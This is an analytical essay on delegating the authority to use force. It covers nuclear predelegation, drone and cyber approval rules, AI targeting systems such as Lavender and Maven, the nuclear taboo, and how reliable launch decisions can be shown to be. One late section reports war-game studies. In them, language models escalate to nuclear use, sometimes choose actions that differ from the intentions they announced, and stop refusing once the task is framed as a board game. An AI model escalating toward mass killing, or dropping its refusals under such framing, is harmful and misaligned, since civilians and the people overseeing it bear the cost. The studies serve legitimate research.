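In late 1956, Eisenhower approved instructions that let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1959, he approved broader instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands.

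*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes three events that would have triggered this authority: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, a nuclear attack on the country, or a major attack on important American forces abroad. An attack on forces abroad could be conventional, so the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed the Americans in West Germany. His authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

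Kennedy left the instructions in force, and Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. That September, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized them for him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The table is based on that memo.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What the commander may attack |
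|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the United States | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union |

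Commanders had the most freedom where targets would be numerous and fast, as we would expect if leaders had too little time to decide each case themselves. But mistakes would also do the least damage in these cases, and Bundy gave that as the reason for the freedom. Eisenhower had believed that using nuclear weapons against military forces alone was "a very much less serious matter". Both explanations fit the table.

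The third row is harder to explain by rarity. The United States would decide whether to retaliate for a nuclear attack once, if ever, yet presidents delegated that decision because they might be dead or out of contact when it had to be made. For one person to keep a decision, it must be rare, and that person must also survive long enough to make it and be able to reach the forces.

#### How presidents narrowed the authority

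Eisenhower worried about imprecise wording from the start. In 1958 he remarked that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions. According to the National Security Archive, he also did not want those officers to pass the authority further down, such as to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Two years later the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but he still recommended the 1964 update.

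Locks gave presidents a physical means of control. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy halted the transfer of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit such locks. In June 1962, he signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which ordered them for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American units. A bomb or long-range warhead would not work until someone entered a numerical code. For weapons that could not take this lock, such as the Nike Hercules, crews would keep an essential arming plug in a safe that destroyed its contents if forced. A study attached to the memorandum estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and be finished in August 1964. The study had no solution for the Davy Crockett, which was too small and might be too close to the front.

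The study pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes to the locks, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, so the locks alone did not determine who was in charge. If necessary, headquarters could release the codes to the field and restore the old readiness. A government could therefore keep tighter control in peacetime than in a crisis.

Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968. Burr (2012) reports in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the earlier version called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow called the old plan "dangerous." Under the new version, commanders could make a limited response against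 the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

The American nuclear stockpile did not peak until 1967, so presidents began tightening control while the arsenal was still growing. Better technology and fear of an accidental war can evidently lead a government to tighten control even when it has many weapons to manage. Secrecy makes it hard to say how far presidents went. Schwartz and Horowitz trace predelegation as far as Reagan's presidency, and nobody outside government knows whether any such instructions remain.

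Vaddi notes in ChinaTalk that the Davy Crockett is gone, but he thinks the United States may have more nuclear weapons for regional wars within a decade. He expects that deciding what to delegate to commanders, and how far to rely on AI's rapid analysis, will become most difficult with those weapons.

### Drone strikes and cyber operations

Since 2013 American presidents have tightened and loosened their control over drone strikes several times, while the weapon has changed little. The Obama White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) did not require the president to approve each strike, though accounts of those years often say he did. He approved an operational plan, which set out the objectives, how long the authority would last and which weapons the agency could use. The head of the agency could then approve a named target if the other relevant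 department heads all agreed and the president had been told. The president made the decision himself if they disagreed, if the target was an American, or if an agency wanted to depart from its plan to act against a fleeting target.

Trump's first administration moved the decision further from the president. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), an agency could propose a "persistent campaign", listing the targets, the expected tempo, the duration and the level at which individual operations would be approved. Commanders in the field could choose their attacks within those limits, as Gulf News explains. The White House justified the change partly by the spread of Islamic State and al-Qaeda networks across the world, which is an argument based on numbers.

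Biden reversed much of this in 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required the president to approve each named person whom an agency wanted to kill. An approval normally lasted until the next annual review, so even this strict rule did not require the president to approve every strike. Trump rescinded it on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also signed a directive easing oversight. A US defense official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders blamed White House involvement for slow responses to targets that might soon move.

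Obama's and Biden's rules applied only outside areas of active hostilities, so they reserved White House attention for places where strikes were relatively few, as the rarity explanation predicts. A strike in a country where the United States is not openly at war is also more likely to cause a diplomatic crisis, which gives a president another reason to watch it closely. The later reversals fit the rarity explanation less well, because Biden could not have taken the decision back if the number of targets had forced presidents to delegate. In June 2025, a few months after loosening the rules for terrorist targets, Trump personally directed the strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites.

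The approval of offensive cyber operations followed a similar course, with speed as the stated reason. A 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, lets the president give the defense secretary "well-defined authorities" for "time-sensitive" operations, according to the Pentagon's general counsel, quoted by MeriTalk. Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that whoever receives the authority can make approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year, so the transfer of authority received little outside scrutiny.

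In August 2026 Trump extended the work of cyber operations to private companies. Under the program described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), firms gather information on criminal groups and propose operations against them. They need the government's express written approval before carrying one out, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. A government can evidently contract out nearly all the labor of an attack and still decide whether it happens. These memoranda cover who may approve an operation but don't specify how much of it can then be automated.

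### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Targeting software increases the number of decisions because it finds more things to attack. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

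They also said that in the first weeks the army permitted officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. It told the Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but remained lawful.

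If the officers' account is right, a person approved each strike but decided very little, because the software had chosen the name and the order had set the acceptable number of deaths. Faster approval let the army strike sooner, and commanders apparently valued that more than a careful check. The army had enough people to check carefully. At half an hour per name, 63 officers could have checked all 37,000 names in about 37 days, and Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists.

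The United States used a different system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. An operator can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have without it.

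Maven also uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder summarizes reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them, gave their coordinates, recommended weapons, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. An opinion article in Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. These figures measure capacity and don't show how many targets people approved.

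Two comparisons indicate how much less human work targeting now takes. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an American targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. If an analyst works about 1,000 hours in six months, his figures imply that the labor per target fell from between 50 and 100 hours to less than five minutes. Sankar is selling the system, and his figures don't measure the quality of the work. Still, even a tenth of that reduction would change what approval means, because the analysts who assembled the evidence were also the people most likely to notice problems with it.

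The pace of the war did not rule out careful checking. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At half an hour per target, 22 people working eight hours a day could have reviewed them all. Some targets would have moved during the review, but the White House total includes 1,450 industrial targets, such as factories, that would not have.

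The time American officers spent on each target is not public. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped his forces make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target, although the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

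On the first day of the war a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to American officials cited by the New York Times, an investigation found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to a military complex. Nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the mistake, and human planners have bombed the wrong buildings many times, but the strike shows why half an hour can matter. An officer who looks only at the target file will approve an out-of-date entry, but might catch the error if there is time to ask when someone last checked the site. Defense One (2026) warns that the Pentagon's hurry to adopt AI could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate the data.

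### Approving an area, a period and a type of target

The number of decisions also depends on what a state counts as one decision, so rarity is partly a choice. Burr writes that the first integrated American nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, provided for a single massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. The president would have attacked every target in the plan with one decision. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, complained that this was "unfair" to China if it had done nothing. The next version let a president withhold the attack on particular countries, so the president had more choices to make in the same few minutes.

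A commander can group conventional attacks in the same way. One approval might cover any missile boat inside a marked square of sea for the next six hours, leaving the weapons to find the boats. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended such legal limits on autonomous weapons, covering target types, duration, area and scale of use. If 1,000 targets a day fell into 20 such groups, an officer could review each group for half an hour and finish in ten hours. Reviewing each target separately for half an hour would take 500 hours.

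This preserves a good deal of control. A person still decides whether to attack, where, for how long and against what, and can first check whether the area is clear of civilians. The limits also cap the damage from a malfunction, since the weapons must stop at the edge of the square or when the six hours run out. But the officer no longer judges each target at the moment of attack, so nobody will notice that a crew is trying to surrender, that what looks like a missile boat is a fishing boat, or that the strike no longer serves a purpose because the war is about to end.

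The loss grows with the size and duration of the approval. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that a civilian vessel sails into the square. The chance that at least one enters is about 11% over six hours and about 62% over two days. By then the officer's original check that the area was clear is of little use, although the approval is still in force. In a busy port or a city, the check might be out of date within ten minutes.

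Some advocates of military AI think humans should not control it by approving each target. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, uses the example of a white van that may carry either explosives or a family. He argues that if soldiers can identify signs of danger, such as the van's route or timing, programmers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he adds, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. Santoro would have people decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, without second-guessing single decisions.

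Santoro is right that a last-second veto adds little if the operator knows no more than the machine. But he assumes there is a deadline, and many of the targets in Iran had none. Moving the decision to the design stage doesn't make it careful, either. If the reports from Gaza are accurate, the limit of 20 civilians was the kind of balance he wants leaders to set in advance, and it allowed large-scale killing over repeated strikes.

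Monitoring also can't catch mistakes before evidence of them arrives. If a system makes 400 attacks a day and a fault raises its error rate to 5%, it hits 20 wrong targets a day. If damage reports take two days, it hits 40 before anyone can see a pattern. Obama's drone rules required a first report within 48 hours of each action. The 2017 rules, which grouped strikes into campaigns, called for a report within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, or when the agency sought to renew its approval. A White House relying on those reports alone might not learn of a mistake made in the first week of a campaign until the campaign was over.

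## The nuclear taboo and whether it restrains automation

American presidents considered using nuclear weapons in several wars after 1945 but never did, even against enemies who had none. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) attributes part of this restraint to a taboo against nuclear use. That taboo may also be why people, rather than automated systems, still decide whether to launch.

### How the taboo developed

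The nuclear taboo did not exist in 1945. Most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as an extension of the bombing that had already flattened German and Japanese cities, and about 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces the change to several pressures. In 1950, 500 million people signed a communist-led petition to ban the bomb, and a worldwide protest movement grew over the following decade. The Soviet Union, which was behind the United States in nuclear weapons, had its own reasons to discredit them. Some leaders came to find the weapons abhorrent, and each year without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify.

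President Truman contributed to the nuclear taboo early on by treating the bomb as a special weapon. In 1946 he refused to let the military keep it and gave custody to a new civilian agency. Only the president could order its use. He later explained that the bomb killed "women and children and unarmed people", so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic bombs with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction.

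Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president before there was much of a taboo, so the taboo can't be the original reason for that policy, although it may have helped to preserve it. Tannenwald thinks the influence ran partly the other way, because Truman's policies encouraged people to see the bomb as different from other weapons.

### Evidence from American wars

Tannenwald compared the bombing of Japan with three later wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation. If only practical considerations had mattered, officials would have talked in private only about the supply of bombs, the available targets and the risk of a wider war. If there had been a taboo, some would also have said that using the weapons was wrong, or that the world would not accept it. A taboo can restrain even a leader who does not believe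 in it, because breaking it is politically damaging.

The Korean War is the best evidence about the taboo, because President Eisenhower wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons. In March 1953 he told his advisers that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed, and said world opinion made using the bomb impossible for the time being. They were speaking privately, not trying to impress an enemy. But two months later the National Security Council approved a plan for a major attack on China that included atomic weapons, in case peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so we don't know whether the taboo would have stopped Eisenhower.

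In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case for considering them. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. President Nixon had fewer scruples, and in 1969 his aides studied nuclear strikes on North Vietnam's rail links to China, but he canceled the wider offensive after mass protests against the war. Fear of war with China also encouraged restraint, so the taboo alone does not explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

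The 1991 war with Iraq is a weaker test because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Still, President Bush decided beforehand not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes," when the defense secretary asked him about nuclear options.

The usual rival explanation is fear of retaliation. Tannenwald accepts it for the United States and the Soviet Union after the late 1950s, when each could devastate the other, but it can't explain restraint toward North Vietnam or Iraq. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, offers a more modest account of those cases. He points out that a real taboo would forbid even discussing nuclear use, whereas nuclear states plan for it and have considered it in many crises. In his view, a tradition of non-use has developed because leaders want to avoid the damage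 to their state's reputation that the weapons' horrific effects would cause. A government could abandon this tradition under enough pressure.

Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's account at least as well as Tannenwald's, since both worried about what others would think. McNamara fits Tannenwald's better, because he insisted in 1997 that world opinion played no part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons and that using them would have been morally unacceptable. Tannenwald herself, however, finds his claim about world opinion implausible.

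If Paul is right, an accidental launch by a machine would damage a state's reputation and bring it no benefit. That is a reason to keep people in charge, but the reputational damage is part of the harm from error, and the same reason would apply to any weapon whose misuse would cause similar outrage. Nuclear weapons would be a separate case only if the restraint on using them were a taboo in the strict sense.

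### What people say in surveys

A strict taboo should hold even when breaking it would be advantageous, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains. Survey experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a story. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Opponents seemed to worry mainly that the precedent would lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

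In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a harsher test, which recreated Truman's choice in an imaginary war with Iran. Most Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, 84% of the strike's supporters held Iran's leaders morally responsible. Sagan and Valentino's 2022 study with Janina Dill covered the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Majorities supported nuclear use when it was the most effective option, but support was lower when many civilians would die.

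Joshua Schwartz ran experiments in the United States and India, summarized in Lawfare, to test whether people judge foreign governments more harshly than their own for using nuclear weapons. American officials predicted in a 1950 policy document that the public would rally behind a nuclear war but that many more people abroad would doubt it was just (Schwartz 2024). Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and they were no less supportive when an ally or partner attacked than when their own government did. This is a problem for Paul's argument, because a state loses little reputation if the public in friendly countries approves. However, none of the targets in the scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

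Other results give the taboo more support. In an experiment that varied the weapon and held the rest of the attack constant, people liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred an attack with a more acceptable weapon even if it was less effective or killed more people. People therefore seem to dislike nuclear weapons as a category, but enough military benefit can outweigh the dislike. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that American troops and veterans are about as likely as the general public to consider nuclear attacks on populated areas unlawful, and that they trust the president's sole authority to launch even less than the public does. People can evidently object to who makes the decision, separately from what the weapon does.

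Vivid information about the harm also reduced support in an experiment summarized in World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, which concluded that the taboo, if there is one, is fragile. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the taboo with the 20th-century norm against strategic bombing. The most recent work, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), draws on experiments since 2019 that varied the Iran scenario and finds no general attitude to nuclear use. Answers depended heavily on context and on the individual.

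Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use invented stories with no real political stakes. Their experiment used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons in the run-up to the 2016 election. The average respondent also differs from the people who restrain a president. Nixon faced large protests and a divided government, and a determined minority can make nuclear use politically damaging even if most people would accept it. The surveys are good evidence against a taboo that nearly everyone shares, but weaker evidence about what leaders would do.

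### Objecting to the weapon and objecting to the machine

A person can believe that nobody should use nuclear weapons, or that no machine should decide to kill, without believing the other. The table compares what each belief implies for three systems.

| System | If using nuclear weapons is wrong | If letting a machine decide to kill is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed interceptor | Nobody should fire it, not even an officer with orders | An officer may fire it, but it should not fire by itself at a crewed aircraft |
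| Conventional autonomous drone | No objection | It should not attack people without a person's approval |
| Automated nuclear retaliation | Unclear, since retaliation is not first use | Wrong, even after a real attack |

The United States deployed such an interceptor, the Nike Hercules, while the taboo was developing. By 1965, State Department planners disliked any use of nuclear explosives. Samuel Cohen, a physicist at RAND, described to them several weapons that used a small nuclear explosion to propel metal or conventional explosives at the enemy. The planners were adamantly opposed, even when the explosion would take place inside the United States. Cohen concluded that the type and location of the explosion made no difference to them.

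President Johnson's administration thought nuclear use in Vietnam almost unthinkable, yet in 1964 he had renewed predelegation, which gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. This authority went to people rather than machines and mostly covered responses to a nuclear attack. But it shows that leaders with a strong aversion to nuclear use may not insist on making every nuclear decision themselves.

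The taboo may even make it easier to automate conventional drones. Tannenwald argues that singling out one kind of weapon can draw attention away from the harm others do. In 1991 American officials said that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral problems of nuclear weapons. American forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast resembled that of a small nuclear weapon, and the bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems indirectly caused many civilian deaths. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions could have the same effect if governments and the public come to see every other kind of automation as acceptable by comparison.

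The taboo against using nuclear weapons and the belief that a person should control their launch are easiest to confuse in automated retaliation. Tannenwald's taboo covers only first use. Perimeter was meant to act after nuclear weapons had already exploded, so the taboo gives no reason to keep a person in such a system, except that a false alarm would turn retaliation into first use. The Soviet designers apparently kept a duty officer anyway, so they must have had a reason other than this taboo.

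McGuire's argument in ChinaTalk closely follows the taboo. He calls nuclear use a barrier that humanity has not crossed since 1945, and says a person must decide whether to cross it because nobody can foresee what would follow. He is much less strict about later decisions, so he does not object to machine decisions as such. Vaddi, by contrast, considers nuclear use a political decision that should draw on the president's own experience and feelings, an argument that could apply equally to starting a conventional war.

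The taboo does provide one indirect reason to keep people in charge. Because it is a belief, it can stop a launch only if someone who holds it, or who fears those who do, has the power to refuse. Eisenhower and Nixon both had time to think about public outrage. A machine's designers would have to build in this hesitation and decide how strong to make it.

### Machine killing without nuclear weapons

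Many people object to machines that kill, whatever the weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that began work in 2013, calls for a treaty to ban or limit such machines. In an Ipsos survey conducted for the campaign in 28 countries at the end of 2020, 61% of adults opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. About two-thirds of the opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, which is the kind of reason we would expect if there were a taboo.

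The objection weakens when people have something to gain. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Support for using nuclear weapons follows the same pattern in surveys. But in almost any modern war, an army can expect to be told that the enemy has autonomous weapons, whereas the conditions that raise support for nuclear use have been rare. Both surveys also predate the heavy use of drones in Ukraine, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

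Officials who argue about autonomous weapons often talk about reliability instead of morality, and an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the weapons work well enough. McGuire notes that Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, did not reject fully autonomous weapons outright but said the technology was not ready. He says the United States has opposed bans because it will likely need such weapons.

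The conditions that produced the nuclear taboo are mostly missing for military automation, although there is a protest movement and some governments favor restrictions. The nuclear taboo grew stronger with every war in which nobody used nuclear weapons, whereas armies use more automation in each new war, which makes it more normal. It is also clear whether an explosion is nuclear, but people can disagree about how much an autonomous weapon's operator decided. If the operator has 20 seconds to approve a target, the decision could be attributed to either the person or the machine. McGuire calls the whole subject "murky" for this reason.

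### Language models in the leader's place

If a machine made or shaped the decision, its tendencies would matter as well as people's beliefs about it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

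The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They rarely launched an all-out attack, but none of them gave in or withdrew, and threats led to escalation more often than to retreat. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating. They mostly discussed nuclear use as a practical matter, although GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a time limit and won 75% of them, compared with none of its games without one.

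Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. The eight models they tested chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. GLM-4.7 threatened nuclear force in 22% of its answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rate of actual use, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all (58%). The other five models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, ERNIE 4.5, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

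Part of the gap between 1.9% and 95% is due to repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the options and the scenarios, including rivals that escalated in response to each other.

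*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt affects how often models recommend a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a conflict with an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the task as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Each model answered 30 times in each situation and language. The table gives the share of launches for two of the models.

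| Situation of the advised country | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English | Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with the opponent | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Winning anyway | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also launched less often in Japanese. GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in most runs whatever the language. In another test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt for the winning country and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

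Touchent suggests that Japanese text more often links nuclear weapons to their victims. Moral language was associated with restraint. When Claude Sonnet used moral terms in English while advising the winning country, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not. This doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasons and its decision together. Other languages could have the opposite effect, which is more worrying for a designer. In French and Portuguese, Gemini Pro launched every time for the country that was already winning.

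OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these studies, so the exact rates are out of date. The design of the games is a more lasting problem. When McGuire said in ChinaTalk that AI was much more likely than people to use nuclear weapons in war games, Vaddi replied that such scenarios are "sometimes contrived". A game about restoring peace after a nuclear attack has to begin with one, and some human players enjoy pretending to use the weapons. Touchent's game is contrived too, because launching always guaranteed victory at no risk. But Eisenhower worried about the taboo even though he believed that nuclear weapons would give him an advantage over an enemy who could not respond in kind.

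## Why the absence of nuclear combat leaves nothing to learn from

Researchers study nuclear decisions through war games because they have no nuclear war to study. The only two nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, hit a country that had no nuclear weapons. No leader has ever had to decide whether to launch while nuclear missiles were on their way.

Armies get two kinds of feedback from using most weapons in combat. Engineers learn how a system fails and try to fix it, and both sides see which weapons are winning, buy more of them and drop the rest. The competitive-pressure argument depends on this second kind, selection, because its premise is that the slower army will lose. But if two nuclear powers never fight, the one that automated its launches never gets a victory that would force the other to copy it.

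### How many trials it would take

A state could try to prove its machine reliable by testing it in peacetime. Suppose it tests the machine on n independent false alarms and the machine never launches. If the true chance of a mistaken launch is p per alarm, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − p)^n. We conventionally reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value we cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for small p because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred perfect trials therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3%.

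In the earlier example, delegating the launch decision did no net harm only if the machine launched on no more than about one extra false alarm in 20,000. Showing that its rate is that low would take about 60,000 trials without a mistake. With one mistake, it would take about 95,000.

Even 60,000 perfect trials would test only how a machine handles false alarms, so one that never launched would pass. Measuring how often a machine misses an attack would require real attacks, and there have been none.

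### What the Cold War alarms can prove

After a series of false alerts, two US senators published unusually detailed counts of American alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of response. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts discussed the sensor data. If the head of NORAD, the North American warning command, saw a possible threat, more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

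The table describes a hypothetical machine, unconnected to any weapon, that watched all the conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 and judged every case correctly. The last column gives the highest false-launch rate that this record could not rule out.

| Trials | Number | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |
| Missile display conferences about a possible threat | 147 | 1 in 50 |
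| All missile display conferences | 3,850 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Trials needed for the break-even rate | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The count of missile display conferences is the largest of the three and the least informative. All but 147 of the conferences were routine, and some merely followed a change in a sensor's position or settings. Not all of them were false alarms, since officers routinely held a conference when a foreign country launched a missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

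*Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists between 43 and 255 conferences a year for 1977 to 1983, apparently leaving out the routine ones. At 255 a year, collecting 60,000 trials would take 235 years.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, counts at least four grave false alarms since the late 1970s, two on each side. Nobody launched, but four correct decisions cannot show that leaders would decide correctly 99% of the time. Barrett and colleagues had the same problem when their model of accidental nuclear war required the probability that a leader would launch on a mistaken warning. For calm periods they had one case, from 1995, when Russian leaders decided not to respond to a Norwegian research rocket. From that case, their formula gives an average estimate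 of a one in three chance of launch. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely. The argument for keeping a person in charge therefore can't rest on a proven human error rate either.

#### Why the alarms are poor trials

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but one fault can cause several alarms. On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed missiles heading for the United States. A faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's messages with twos. Three days later the chip caused another alarm while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. A machine that handled both alarms correctly would have passed the same test twice. If alarms came in batches of ten with a shared cause, and the machine always gave the same answer within a batch, 60,000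 alarms would count as only 6,000 independent trials, and the bound would be one in 2,000.

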